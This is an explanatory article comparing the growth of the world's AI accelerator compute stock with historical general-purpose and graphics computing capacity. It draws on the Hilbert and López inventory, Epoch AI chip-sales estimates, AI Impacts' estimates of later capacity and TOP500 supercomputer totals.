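# Growth of the AI compute stock compared with the historical growth of world computing capacity

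## What is being compared and how growth is measured

World computing capacity is the total number of operations per second that all the world's computers could carry out, including servers, phones, and the controllers in cars and washing machines. The AI compute stock is the part of that capacity that comes from AI accelerators, which are chips built or mainly sold for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators. Examples include Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs. Comparing their growth with that of world capacity can help show whether the recent build-up of AI hardware continues an old trend in computing or departs from it.

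The usual reference for computing as a whole is Hilbert and López (2011), *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, which inventoried the world's devices from 1986 to 2007. It found that general-purpose capacity grew by 58% a year. General-purpose capacity is the capacity of machines whose users choose the task, such as PCs, servers, phones, game consoles, pocket calculators and supercomputers. The paper separately totaled application-specific capacity for a sample of graphics processors, signal processors and microcontrollers, which have fixed roles.

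Most of the AI figures come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its open database, *AI Chip Sales*, contains estimates of the accelerators sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that computing power from Nvidia's chips alone has grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019, and that computing power from all the major designers' chips together has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The historical inventory and the AI record have no years in common and use different units, so any comparison has to account for both differences.

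### Stock, additions and use

A stock is what exists at a given date. Additions are what manufacturers deliver during a quarter or a year. The two are tied together by simple bookkeeping: this year's stock equals last year's stock, plus additions, minus whatever owners have retired. Dividing through by last year's stock gives the growth factor, the number by which the stock multiplies in a year:

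growth factor = 1 + (additions − retirements) / last year's stock

Epoch doesn't subtract retired accelerators, reasoning that they last several years and that recent sales make up most of the total. This seems fine while sales grow quickly, but the approximation would get worse if sales levelled off.

The stock of AI compute and the amount added each year can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. By the formula above, the 2025 additions were twice the stock at the start of the year. A figure for "AI compute growth" may refer to either quantity, so the reader has to check which.

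Both records measure installed capacity, meaning what the devices could do if they all ran at full speed all the time. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, calculate it by multiplying the number of devices of each kind by the performance of one device and adding up the products. They estimated that people used only 6–9% of installed general-purpose capacity over the two decades. Even that figure is too high, because it counts every hour in which someone sat at the machine, even if the processor was idle. Servers ran for about a third of the time, considerably more than home PCs or consoles. Data-center accelerators presumably also run for more of the day than home PCs, so a comparison of installed capacity probably understates AI's share of the computing actually done.

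Epoch counts AI chips when sellers deliver them, not when data centers switch them on. By the end of 2025, cumulative sales were equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of those were running; if it takes two, about 12 million were. The delay greatly affects the estimate of running compute but has very little effect on the growth factor, because a constant delay shifts the curve to the right without changing its slope.

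Growth per person is lower than growth in the total, but the difference is small at rates this fast. World population rose from about 5 billion to about 6.7 billion between 1986 and 2007, roughly 1.4% a year, so a total that grew by 58% a year grew by about 56% per person.

The compute used to train the most notable AI models is often cited in this context, but it is a different measure from the compute stock. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that it has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. Developers can increase training compute by using more of the existing chips for a single run or by running them for longer, so it can grow faster than the stock for years without chip production speeding up.

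### Units

An instruction is an elementary step of a program, such as adding two whole numbers or fetching a value from memory. The historical inventory measures computing capacity in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), as rated by a small test program called Dhrystone 1.1. Hilbert and López acknowledge that the rating depends on the processor's architecture and on the speed of input and output. They chose it because most records from the 1980s and 1990s use it, and they claim no theoretical merit for it. Supercomputers and graphics processors are usually rated in FLOP/s, which they converted to MIPS.

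FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second. These operations are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. AI estimates use FLOP/s because neural networks consist almost entirely of this kind of arithmetic. One instruction on a modern chip can trigger many floating-point operations or none, so there is no fixed conversion between instructions per second and FLOP/s.

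A FLOP/s figure also means little without its number format, the count of bits (64, 32, 16 or 8) that the chip uses for each number. Operations on fewer bits take less work, and peak speed usually rises in inverse proportion to the bit count, so the same chip does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Comparing a 16-bit total from one year with an 8-bit total from a later year therefore overstates hardware growth by a factor of about two.

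The H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up different chips. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, Nvidia's main accelerator in 2023 and 2024, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100, so the roughly 226,000 A100s that Epoch estimates Nvidia sold in the second quarter of 2022 count as about 71,000 H100-equivalents. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), an earlier Epoch estimate, used 16-bit performance instead. Most chips speed up by the same proportion when the number of bits is halved, so this change affects few of the ratios between chips. That makes H100-equivalents safer than raw FLOP/s for comparisons over time. However, the ratios are based on specifications, and chips in real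 use can fall short of their specifications by different amounts.

### Growth factors and doubling times

Hilbert and López report growth as a percentage, Epoch mostly as a multiple, and Moore's law comes as a doubling time. Percentages convert easily: 58% growth is a growth factor of 1.58, and a factor of 3.3 is 230% growth. For the doubling time, let *g* be the yearly growth factor and *m* the number of months in which the quantity doubles. Then *g* raised to the power *m*/12 equals 2, and taking logarithms gives

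*m* = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

A quantity that grows by a factor of 1.58 per year doubles in 12 × ln 2 / ln 1.58 = 12 × 0.693 / 0.457 = 18.2 months. The same calculation gives the following doubling times for the other relevant rates.

| Growth factor per year | What grows at this rate | Doubling time | Multiplication over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | Transistors on a chip, under Moore's law | 24 months | 5.6 |
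| 1.58 | General-purpose capacity, 1986–2007 | 18 months | 9.8 |
| 2.3 | Computing power of Nvidia's AI chips since 2019 | 10 months | 64 |
| 3.3 | Computing power of all major designers' AI chips since 2022 | 7 months | 391 |

Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, which it describes as a doubling every nine months. As a check, the doubling-time formula gives 9.1 months for that growth rate.

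Small differences between yearly growth factors become large after a few years of compounding. A factor of 3.3 is only about twice a factor of 1.58, but if two quantities start equal and grow at these rates, the faster one is about 40 times larger after five years. Doubling times make the gap clearer, since the faster quantity doubles 2.6 times while the slower one doubles once.

Moore's law describes one chip, not the world's stock of them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the period to two years, which gives the factor of 1.41 a year. World capacity can grow faster than that because factories can make more or larger chips and designers can get more work out of each transistor. Until the early 2000s, clock speeds rose as well. Dividing the growth factors roughly separates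 these contributions from Moore's law. For general-purpose capacity, 1.58 / 1.41 is 1.12, so everything apart from transistor counts added about 12% a year. For the AI chips of all major designers since 2022, 3.3 / 1.41 is 2.3, so the other contributions alone would have more than doubled the stock each year. This is crude, because transistor counts have not kept exactly to Moore's schedule, but it does mean that better transistors can't account for most of the AI growth. A large part must come from more chips, bigger chips or different designs.

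### Why a young stock grows fast

A stock that starts near zero grows quickly at first even if its production is not speeding up. Suppose the world owns 10 units of a new kind of machine and a factory delivers 100 more every year. The stock at the end of each year is 110, 210, 310, 410 and 510, so the annual growth factors are 11, 1.9, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2. The first two years alone would look like explosive growth and the last two like a marked slowdown, even though the factory's output was constant.

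When additions grow by a steady factor, the stock's growth factor starts above that factor and falls towards it. Epoch estimates that the stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 and that additions that year were 2.7 times those of 2024. If the stock at the end of 2024 is one unit, additions were two units in 2025 and 0.74 of a unit in 2024, which leaves a stock of 0.26 at the end of 2023. The stock therefore grew roughly fourfold in 2024. Because the inputs are rounded, any factor from about 3.4 to 4.5 would fit them, but across that whole range the stock grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, even though additions were still growing 2.7-fold.

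The early Nvidia record shows the same pattern. In Epoch AI's table, the cumulative performance of the company's chips was 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s in the first quarter of 2017 and grew by factors of 5.2, 3.9 and 2.5 over the next three years. Some of the first jump occurs because the count leaves out older hardware and so starts from too small a base. The table contains only zeros and blanks before 2017, although Nvidia had been selling data-center chips such as the K20 since 2012.

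The growth of world computing capacity from 1986 was not inflated by a small starting stock, because machines had been accumulating for decades. Some categories of computing were young then, however, and may be a fairer comparison for a young AI stock than the total. Additions to the stock are a useful second measure because they don't accumulate. They reduce the distortion but don't remove it, since a new product's first sales are usually small too.

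### Growth out of line, or computing that moved

The comparison bears on two questions. The first is whether AI compute has grown faster than the historical record of computing would suggest, after accounting for the small base, the units and the choice of baseline. The second is how much of that growth displaced other computing. AI accelerators use wafers, memory, money and data-center space that could have gone to ordinary servers, phones or consoles. Growth that took these resources from other computing is reallocation, and growth beyond the computing capacity the world would otherwise have had is new capacity.

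A hypothetical example shows why answering one question doesn't settle the other. Suppose world capacity is 100 units, including 10 units of AI accelerators, and the AI part triples in a year to 30. If total capacity grows by the historical 58%, to 158, then AI capacity has grown far faster than the historical rate even though the total has grown at exactly that rate. All other computing has grown by 42%, from 90 to 128. At the historical rate it would have reached 142, which is 14 units more. AI may have taken the resources for those 14 units, or demand for other computers may already have been slowing, in which case the AI growth was largely new capacity. The totals are the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes separate evidence about factories, prices and budgets.

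## World computing capacity from 1986 to 2007: the Hilbert and López inventory

Hilbert and López estimated the total by multiplying the number of installed devices of each type by their performance and adding up the results, because there is no census of the world's computers. They applied this method to 60 technologies that store, communicate or compute information, using 1,120 sources, roughly 300 of which concern computing. Hilbert (2014), *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by more...*, reworks the same data and lists 66 subtypes of computer, each with its own performance.

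The inventory uses databases of international organisations, market research, manufacturers' sales reports and specifications, and many records that individuals kept for their own purposes. Hilbert and López relied on collections by Roy Longbottom and John McCallum for the speed of PCs and professional machines, and on TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest machines, for supercomputers.

Because the computers in use in any year vary in age, Hilbert and López treated each year's stock as the accumulation of several years' purchases, each with the performance of its own year. The PCs in use in 2000, for example, included some from 1996, which were much slower than new ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people own 100 million PCs: 30 million from this year at 1,000 MIPS each, 40 million from last year at 700, and 30 million from the year before at 500. The capacity of this stock is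 30 × 1,000 + 40 × 700 + 30 × 500 = 73,000 million MIPS. Multiplying all 100 million machines by the speed of the newest model would give 100,000 million, which is 37% too much. Epoch AI's count of AI chips also adds up each period's sales at the performance of the chips sold.

Many of the numbers Hilbert and López needed did not exist, so they filled gaps by linear or exponential interpolation. Where sources conflicted, they looked for a reasonable middle value. For countries without individual figures, they used one profile for the developed members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and another for the rest of the world. Exponential interpolation assigns a constant growth rate to the missing years, so the series is more reliable for growth over several years than for growth in any single year.

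### Why the computing figures are weaker than the rest

Hilbert and López call the theoretical, methodological and statistical bases of their computing estimates "less solid" than those for storage and communication. Stored and transmitted information has an accepted unit, the bit, which Claude Shannon defined in 1948 as the amount of information that halves the receiver's uncertainty. Bits can measure a vinyl record, a phone call and a hard disk on the same scale. To count in bits, Hilbert and López estimated how far the best algorithms of 2007 could compress each kind of content and used the compressed size.

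A computer's performance depends on its program as well as its hardware, and no generally accepted theory provides an ultimate measure of it. Hilbert and López used MIPS as a practical substitute.

Hilbert and López corrected for better compression, and in principle they could also have corrected for better software. In their 2012 article, they point out that 1 MIPS could carry out tasks in 2007 that it could not in 1986, because programmers had found faster algorithms. They treat an algorithm that runs twice as fast as equivalent to about a year and a half of hardware progress. But correcting for software worldwide would require knowing which algorithms PCs, phones and supercomputers run and how often, and nobody collects those statistics.

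The resulting series measures hardware alone, which makes it reasonably comparable with the AI compute stock, also a hardware measure. Comparing it with "effective compute", which multiplies AI hardware by the gains from better algorithms, would count software progress on only one side.

### From pocket calculators to PCs, consoles and phones

General-purpose computing capacity rose about 21,000-fold, from 3.0 × 10^8 MIPS in 1986 to 6.4 × 10^12 MIPS in 2007, and the mix of devices changed almost completely.

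| Year | General-purpose capacity (MIPS) | Main contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3.0 × 10^8 | Pocket calculators, 41% |
| 1993 | 4.4 × 10^9 | Growth came mainly from PCs, servers and mainframes |
| 2000 | 2.9 × 10^11 | PCs, 86% |
| 2007 | 6.4 × 10^12 | PCs, 66%; game consoles, 25%; mobile phones, 6%; servers and mainframes, 3% |

Calculators' share of world computing capacity fell from 41% in 1986 to about 0.03% in 2007, but their combined capacity grew about 16-fold, to about 1.9 × 10^9 MIPS. Their capacity grew by about 14% a year, while the total grew far faster.

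Phones allow a rough check on the method, since the *Science* paper gives both their total capacity and their number. The world's 3.4 billion phones had 3.7 × 10^11 MIPS in 2007, or about 110 MIPS each. This counts only the processor that runs the owner's programs. The general-purpose total leaves out other parts, such as the signal processors in phones and the microcontrollers in PCs.

New kinds of devices supplied much of the growth after 2000. PC capacity rose from about 2.5 × 10^11 MIPS in 2000 to 4.2 × 10^12 in 2007, or about 50% a year. The rest of the general-purpose total rose from about 0.4 × 10^11 to 2.2 × 10^12, or about 77% a year, and by 2007 most of it was consoles and phones. The newer part of the total was growing considerably faster than the established part, as AI accelerators are today.

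Supercomputers never reached 0.5% of the world's installed computing capacity. Servers and mainframes also had a small share by 2007, which Hilbert and López expected to surprise readers.

### Growth in each seven-year period

The four values of the series give three periods of seven years. To get the yearly growth factor for a period, divide the last value by the first and take the seventh root:

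- 1986 to 1993: 4.4 × 10^9 / 3.0 × 10^8 = 14.7, and the seventh root is 1.47, or 47% a year.
- 1993 to 2000: 2.9 × 10^11 / 4.4 × 10^9 = 65.9, and the seventh root is 1.82, or 82% a year.
- 2000 to 2007: 6.4 × 10^12 / 2.9 × 10^11 = 22.1, and the seventh root is 1.56, or 56% a year.

Over the whole 21 years, the average annual growth factor is 1.61. Hilbert finds the same rates and splits each into growth in the number of devices and growth in average performance per device. These multiply, so 8% more devices and 36% more performance per device give a factor of 1.08 × 1.36 = 1.47.

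| Growth per year | 1986–1993 | 1993–2000 | 2000–2007 | 1986–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose capacity | 47% | 82% | 56% | 61% |
| – number of devices | 8% | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| – performance per device | 36% | 70% | 42% | 49% |
| Application-specific sample | 70% | 87% | 101% | 86% |
| – number of devices | 16% | 15% | 11% | 14% |
| – performance per device | 47% | 63% | 81% | 63% |

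Hilbert concludes that better hardware drove the growth of computing far more than additional hardware. That seems right, but "performance per device" is an average over everything from calculators to supercomputers. When people switch from calculators to PCs, the average rises even if no chip has improved. Some of the 49% must come from this shift, and the published table doesn't separate it out.

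The split also shows that general-purpose capacity closely followed Moore's law. Performance per device grew by a factor of 1.49 a year, which is Moore's 1.41 × 1.06, and the number of devices grew by a factor of 1.08 a year. Transistor counts could therefore account for most of the historical growth, with small contributions from more machines and from other improvements in performance per device.

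The text of Hilbert's article mistakenly gives 61% and 86% as growth in the number of general-purpose and application-specific computers. In his table, those are the growth rates for total capacity, and the number of devices grew by 8% and 14%.

An error in the totals affects the annual growth rate less over a longer period. If the true 2007 figure were double or half the estimate, the rate for 1986 to 2007 would be 66% or 56% instead of 61%, because the 21st root of 2 is only 1.034. The rate for 2000 to 2007 would be 72% or 41% instead of 56%. The long-run rate is therefore fairly robust, but the apparent slowdown after 2000 depends on the figures for 2000 and 2007 being about equally accurate.

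### The published 58% is growth per person

The abstract of the *Science* paper gives the growth of general-purpose capacity as 58% a year and doesn't mention population. In the body of the paper, Hilbert and López describe that 58% as growth per person, and likewise the 83% they give for the application-specific sample. The capacity series confirms this. Total general-purpose capacity grew by a factor of 1.607 a year and world population by about 1.014, so capacity per person grew by 1.607 / 1.014 = 1.585. For the application-specific sample, the result is 1.857 / 1.014 = 1.83.

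Hilbert and López use the total growth rates, 61% and 86%, in their 2012 article. These are the right figures to compare with growth in the AI compute stock, because estimates of AI compute are also totals. The 58% rate is already per person, so subtracting population growth from it to get 56% deducts population growth twice.

Using the annual growth factor for total capacity (1.61) instead of the one for capacity per person (1.58) makes little difference over a few years. Capacity grows 10.8-fold in five years instead of 9.8-fold, and the doubling time falls from 18.2 months to about 17.5. Over the full 21 years, the two results differ by about a third, because world population grew by that much.

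### What the 88% peak measures

The highest growth figure in the *Science* paper is 88%, for 1998. The chart behind this figure divides each year's general-purpose computing capacity by the sum of the capacities of all earlier years back to 1977, so 88% is not the increase in capacity from 1997 to 1998.

The two measures agree when growth is steady. If capacity multiplies by *g* every year, the capacities of all earlier years add up to 1/*g* + 1/*g*² + … = 1/(*g* − 1) times this year's capacity. The ratio of this year's capacity to that sum is then *g* − 1, the ordinary growth rate. Starting the sum in 1977 changes little, since at 40% growth the nine years before 1986 account for about 95% of the full sum.

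When growth speeds up, the ratio of a year's capacity to the sum of all previous years' capacities lags behind the annual growth rate. Suppose capacity has grown by 40% a year for a long time and is now 1 unit. The capacities of all years so far, including this one, add up to 3.5 units. If capacity doubles to 2 units the next year, annual growth is 100%, but the ratio is 2 / 3.5, or 57%. If capacity doubles again the year after, the ratio rises to 4 / 5.5, or 73%, although annual growth is still 100%.

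One can convert the ratio back into ordinary growth. Let *r* be this year's ratio and *p* the ratio of the year before. Everything up to last year adds up to (1 + 1/*p*) times last year's capacity, and this year's capacity is *r* times that sum, so

growth factor = *r* × (1 + 1/*p*)

The ratio peaked at 0.88 in 1998, so the 1997 ratio was at most 0.88. Capacity therefore grew by a factor of at least 0.88 × (1 + 1/0.88) = 1.88 in 1998, which is ordinary growth of 88%, and probably more. If the 1997 ratio was 0.80, capacity grew by a factor of 1.98. Ordinary growth was higher than the ratio in the early years, averaging 47% from 1986 to 1993, while the paper puts the ratio at about 40% until the early 1990s.

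After the peak, the ratio overstates the ordinary growth rate instead, because the ratio is falling. Hilbert and López put it at roughly 60% for the most recent years, while ordinary growth averaged 56% from 2000 to 2007.

General-purpose computing capacity probably nearly doubled in at least one year between 1986 and 2007. This matters for claims that AI compute is growing at an unprecedented rate, because the 21-year average hides the fastest periods. Interpolation in the series makes growth in the fastest year uncertain, so the average growth of 82% a year from 1993 to 2000 is a more reliable measure of a fast period.

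### Installed capacity and used capacity

All of these figures describe installed capacity. For general-purpose computers, Hilbert and López estimate that used capacity was between 5.8% and 9.1% of installed capacity over the period.

This has little effect on the growth rate. Even if the used share had moved from one end of that range to the other between 1986 and 2007, used capacity would have grown 57% to 64% a year, compared with 61% for installed capacity.

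Measuring used rather than installed capacity has a much larger effect on the mix of devices. In 1986, pocket calculators held 41% of installed capacity, but servers and mainframes accounted for 89% of used capacity. By 2007 most used capacity had moved to smaller machines. PCs had the largest share by both measures, with 52% of used capacity and 66% of installed capacity. Servers and mainframes had 11% of used capacity and 3% of installed capacity, and supercomputers had 4% and 0.3%.

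The estimate probably still undercounts the big machines, because it counts idle hours as use and their processors are busier than a phone's. Hilbert and López acknowledge this bias and say they had no statistics on how busy the processors were. James Short, Roger Bohn and Chaitanya Baru, who made a more detailed inventory of enterprise servers, agreed with them that these servers run for about a third of the time.

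There is no matching estimate for graphics processors or other application-specific chips. A graphics processor in a 2007 office PC, which spent most of the day drawing documents and web pages, presumably used very little of its peak performance. The total installed capacity of these chips is enormous, but it is a poor measure of how much computing they did.

### Graphics processors and the application-specific sample

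Hilbert and López included application-specific computers, which have a fixed role, only to show that these chips compute more in total than the general-purpose computers that people direct, and that the difference was growing. A sample of three prominent groups was enough to show this: digital signal processors, which translate between analog and digital signals in devices such as modems and cameras; microcontrollers, which run appliances and car electronics; and graphics processors. They consider their general-purpose inventory complete, but not their application-specific one.

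Together with the general-purpose figures, the sample gives a much larger total for the world:

| Year | Both groups together (MIPS) | General-purpose share |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 7.3 × 10^8 | 41% |
| 1993 | 2.25 × 10^10 | 20% |
| 2000 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 16% |
| 2007 | 1.96 × 10^14 | 3% |

In 1986 the sample totaled 4.3 × 10^8 MIPS, 90% of it from microcontrollers. Microcontrollers provided most of the world's computing capacity until the mid-1990s, when graphics processors took over. By 2007 the sample totaled 1.9 × 10^14 MIPS, 97% of it from graphics processors. Their share, about 1.8 × 10^14 MIPS, was 29 times the capacity of all the world's general-purpose computers that year. The plausibility of such a large 2007 total is disputed.

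The combined capacity of both groups grew by 81% a year from 1986 to 2007, while general-purpose capacity grew by 61%. Graphics processors account for nearly all of the difference. When they are excluded, the signal processors and microcontrollers that remain had about 3% of 1.9 × 10^14 MIPS in 2007 and close to 4 × 10^8 MIPS in 1986. Their capacity grew by roughly 57% a year, about as fast as that of PCs and servers. Rounding in the published shares changes this result by only two or three percentage points. The historical baseline is therefore about 60% or about 80% a year, depending on whether graphics chips are counted.

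The graphics total also depends on the conversion from FLOP/s to MIPS. Hilbert and López give no conversion factor in the 2012 article, and the detailed assumptions for computing are in Section E of their appendix, *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (López and Hilbert, 2012). Any conversion factor is partly a convention, because a graphics processor applies one operation to many numbers at once, while Dhrystone tests how fast a processor runs an ordinary program.

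If the conversion factor were ten times too high for graphics processors, their corrected 2007 total would be 1.8 × 10^13 MIPS. That is still almost three times the general-purpose capacity, so the paper's main claim would still hold. The combined growth rate would fall from 81% to about 66%. The total is therefore very sensitive to the conversion, and the long-run growth rate is moderately sensitive.

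The growth rate of graphics processors alone doesn't depend on the factor, as long as the inventory uses the same one in every year. The published totals bracket that rate for 2000 to 2007. If "took over" means that graphics processors supplied more than half of all computing capacity in 2000, they had at least 0.9 × 10^12 MIPS then. They can't have had more than the whole sample, about 1.5 × 10^12. Reaching 1.8 × 10^14 by 2007 therefore takes a growth factor of 2.0 to 2.1 a year, sustained for seven years, well before anyone sold graphics processors for training neural networks on a large scale. That is slightly below the factor of 2.3 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's AI chips since 2019, but well below the 3.3 for all major designers since 2022.

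Graphics processors were still fairly new in 2000, so some of this growth comes from a small base. But Nvidia's AI accelerators descend directly from them, so graphics processors are probably a closer historical match than PCs or calculators.

AI accelerators could reasonably be compared with either of two baselines in the inventory. Hilbert and López sorted computers by who decides what they do. They counted graphics processors as application-specific because these drew the screen and their owners couldn't change that. Engineers write the programs that run on today's AI accelerators, so by this definition the accelerators are general-purpose, like supercomputers. In design and ancestry, however, they are closer to graphics processors. The definition therefore supports a comparison with the 61% rate, while the hardware supports one with graphics processors.

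The appendix to the 2012 article slightly revised some of the 2007 figures. For example, it raised the estimate of stored information from 295 to 309 exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The computing totals still match those in *Science* to the printed precision. The later updates that Hilbert and López list cover only storage and telecommunication, so their computing series ends in 2007.

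## Estimating world computing capacity after 2007

Nobody has repeated Hilbert and López's inventory for a later year, so there is no comparable count of the world's other computers for the period in which AI accelerators appeared. Researchers have tried to estimate later capacity by extending the old growth rate, by dividing hardware spending by hardware prices, and by adding up the parts of world computing for which counts exist. The estimates vary widely. Two of them, for 2014 and 2015, differ by a factor of between about seven and several thousand.

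### Extending the old growth rate

In early 2014 Vipul Naik compiled research notes on the distribution of the world's computation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He warned that nobody had vetted them independently. For general-purpose machines, he started from the 2007 total of 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second, applied the 18-month doubling time, and estimated that the 2014 total was 15 to 50 times as large. Doubling every 18 months for seven years gives a factor of about 25, and his range corresponds to growth of 47% to 75% a year.

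His guess for all hardware, including graphics processors and other application-specific chips, was much larger, at 10 to 1,000 zettaFLOP/s (10^22 to 10^24 operations per second) if everything ran at full speed. The lower end is close to a simple extrapolation, since the inventory's combined total of 1.96 × 10^20, growing 81% a year for seven years, reaches 1.2 × 10^22. The upper end would have required capacity to multiply by 3.4 every year, faster than even graphics processor capacity grew before 2007.

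Naik added that running all this hardware at once would use a prohibitive amount of energy. He put the electricity use of all computing at about 1 petawatt-hour a year, an average of 114 gigawatts. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the most energy-efficient supercomputer of June 2026 performs 73 billion 64-bit operations per second for each watt. Even at that efficiency, 10 zettaFLOP/s would draw about 136 gigawatts, and the hardware of 2014 was far less efficient. This makes the upper part of the range hard to believe, but it doesn't rule out the estimate, because most computers are idle most of the time.

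The same extrapolation to the end of 2025 gives 3.4 × 10^22 instructions per second for general-purpose machines, assuming 61% annual growth, and about 8.5 × 10^24 for the combined total, assuming 81%.

*GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (Azhar, Candelon and colleagues, 2024) gives some independent support for a rate near 60%, estimating that the world's supply of computing grew by about that much a year from 1971 to 2023. The estimate comes from multiplying the number of devices by their average performance in those two years, counting mainframes and minicomputers in 1971 and PCs, mobile devices and servers in 2023. Because it uses only two points, 52 years apart, it can't show whether growth slowed after 2007. The average would be the same if capacity grew by 65% a year until 2007 and 49% a year afterwards, or by 70% and then 40%.

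### Hardware spending and the AI Impacts puzzle

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, noticed that Naik's numbers implied an implausibly high value for the world's computing hardware. Grace (2016) tripled his 2014 range to allow for two more years of growth at 85% a year, which gave 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s. At $3 per billion FLOP/s, that hardware would have been worth $10^14 to $10^16. Total world wealth was about $2.5 × 10^14, so the hardware would have made up between 40% and 4,000% of it.

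She considered two explanations that didn't require the hardware estimate to be wrong. One was that most of the world's capacity was in large projects that paid unusually low prices. But her price figures already included supercomputers, and Titan, a large American one, didn't seem cheaper per operation than its component chips. The other was that the wealth figure was wrong, but she found roughly the same anomaly when she compared the value of the computing used each year with world output. She concluded that the hardware estimate was wrong.

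The fuller calculation is in AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity*, and it starts from spending:

- Market reports suggested that the world spent $300 billion to $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015.
- At $3 per billion FLOP/s, that money buys 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s.
- If hardware lasts three years and the two previous years' purchases were similar, the stock is three times as large, or 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21.
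- Earlier purchases were probably smaller, and a lot of hardware costs more than the cheapest kind, so AI Impacts lowered the bottom of the range by a factor of four, to 7.5 × 10^19.
- That is less than the 2007 total, and the stock is unlikely to have shrunk, so AI Impacts raised the bottom again, to 2 × 10^20.

AI Impacts' final range for the end of 2015 is 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 2–15% of the low end of Naik's range. This implies that capacity grew by a factor of 1 to 7.5 after 2007. AI Impacts spread the growth over nine years and got 0–25% a year, but there are only eight years between the end of 2007 and the end of 2015, which raises the upper figure to 29%. The lower figure is 0% only because AI Impacts set the bottom of the range equal to the 2007 total.

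Grace also checked whether the 2007 total had the same problem. At roughly $0.005 per MIPS, the inventory's 2 × 10^14 MIPS would have cost about $1 trillion, or 1.5% of that year's world output, which is plausible. But a single price can't fit all the hardware in the total. At $0.005 per MIPS, the 4.2 × 10^12 MIPS in all the world's PCs in 2007 would have been worth only $21 billion, while hardware revenue in 2009 was $193 billion to $320 billion, according to market reports that AI Impacts cites. The price is far too low for PCs, and it may be too high for graphics processors, which made up over 90% of the total. The check therefore shows that the 2007 figure isn't absurd, but doesn't confirm it.

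The weakest input is probably the 2015 price. Sony's PlayStation 4 went on sale in 2013 for $399, with a graphics processor that peaks at 1.84 trillion 32-bit operations per second. That is $0.22 per billion FLOP/s, about a fourteenth of the price AI Impacts used for the cheapest hardware of 2015. At the console's price, the hardware at the low end of Grace's puzzle would cost under 3% of world wealth instead of about 40%. The contradiction is then much milder than she thought, but the low end is still implausible, because $6.5 trillion is more than four years of spending at even the highest estimate, and all of it would have to buy hardware at the console's price.

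A lower price also raises AI Impacts' replacement for Naik's estimate, by a factor of up to 14. An error in the other direction partly offsets this, because the calculation assumes all hardware spending buys the cheapest operations available, when much of it pays for screens, storage and network equipment. AI Impacts now warns at the top of the page that it is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015.

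Repeating the price test with recent hardware does rule out a simple continuation of the combined trend. Nvidia's RTX 4060, a mainstream gaming card, launched in 2023 at $299 and peaks at about 15 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or $0.02 per billion. At that price, the 8.5 × 10^24 operations per second extrapolated for 2025 would cost $170 trillion, more than the world's annual economic output.

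If growth did fall from over 60% to 25% or less, the price of computing may have been falling more slowly, or people may have cut their spending because extra hardware no longer brought large returns. AI Impacts suggested both explanations, but neither the page nor Grace's post gives a definite cause. Part of the slowdown may also be an artifact of units. AI Impacts treated instructions per second as equivalent to FLOP/s, so if the inventory's conversion overstated the capacity of graphics processors, the 2007 starting point is too high and later growth looks too low.

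In *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), AI Impacts applied a similar method to graphics processors and Google's TPUs only. It multiplied each year's market size by that year's performance per dollar and by the share of chips still working, then added up the results. The total was 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s, mostly at 32 bits, with a range of 1.41 to 7.77 × 10^21. The lower bound assumes that chips last about three years, as they tend to in data centers. The upper bound assumes that every chip sold since 2010 still works.

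The 2023 figure implies growth of about 22% a year (range 14–28%) from the inventory's 2007 figure for graphics processors, 1.8 × 10^20 MIPS-based operations. This agrees with the earlier result, but both comparisons start from the same doubtful 2007 figure. The 2023 total also includes Nvidia's data-center chips along with gaming cards and the graphics built into ordinary processors, so it can't be used as a count of non-AI computing.

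### Supercomputers

The TOP500 list has used the same test twice a year since 1993, so its total is the only long series that runs through 2007 without a change of method. The test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), times a machine as it solves a large system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. Totals in the table are in exaFLOP/s (10^18 operations per second).

| Date | Combined performance of the 500 systems (exaFLOP/s) | Growth per year since the previous row |
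|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 0.00000117 | |
| June 2014 | 0.274 | 80% |
| June 2018 | 1.21 | 45% |
| June 2021 | 2.8 | 32% |
| June 2024 | 8.21 | 43% |
| June 2026 | 18.73 | 51% |

The totals for 1993 and 2018 come from TOP500 (2018), those for 2014 and 2021 from Vice and NLA Group (2021), and the one for 2024 from *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026). From 2014 to 2026 the total grew about 42% a year, roughly half the earlier rate.

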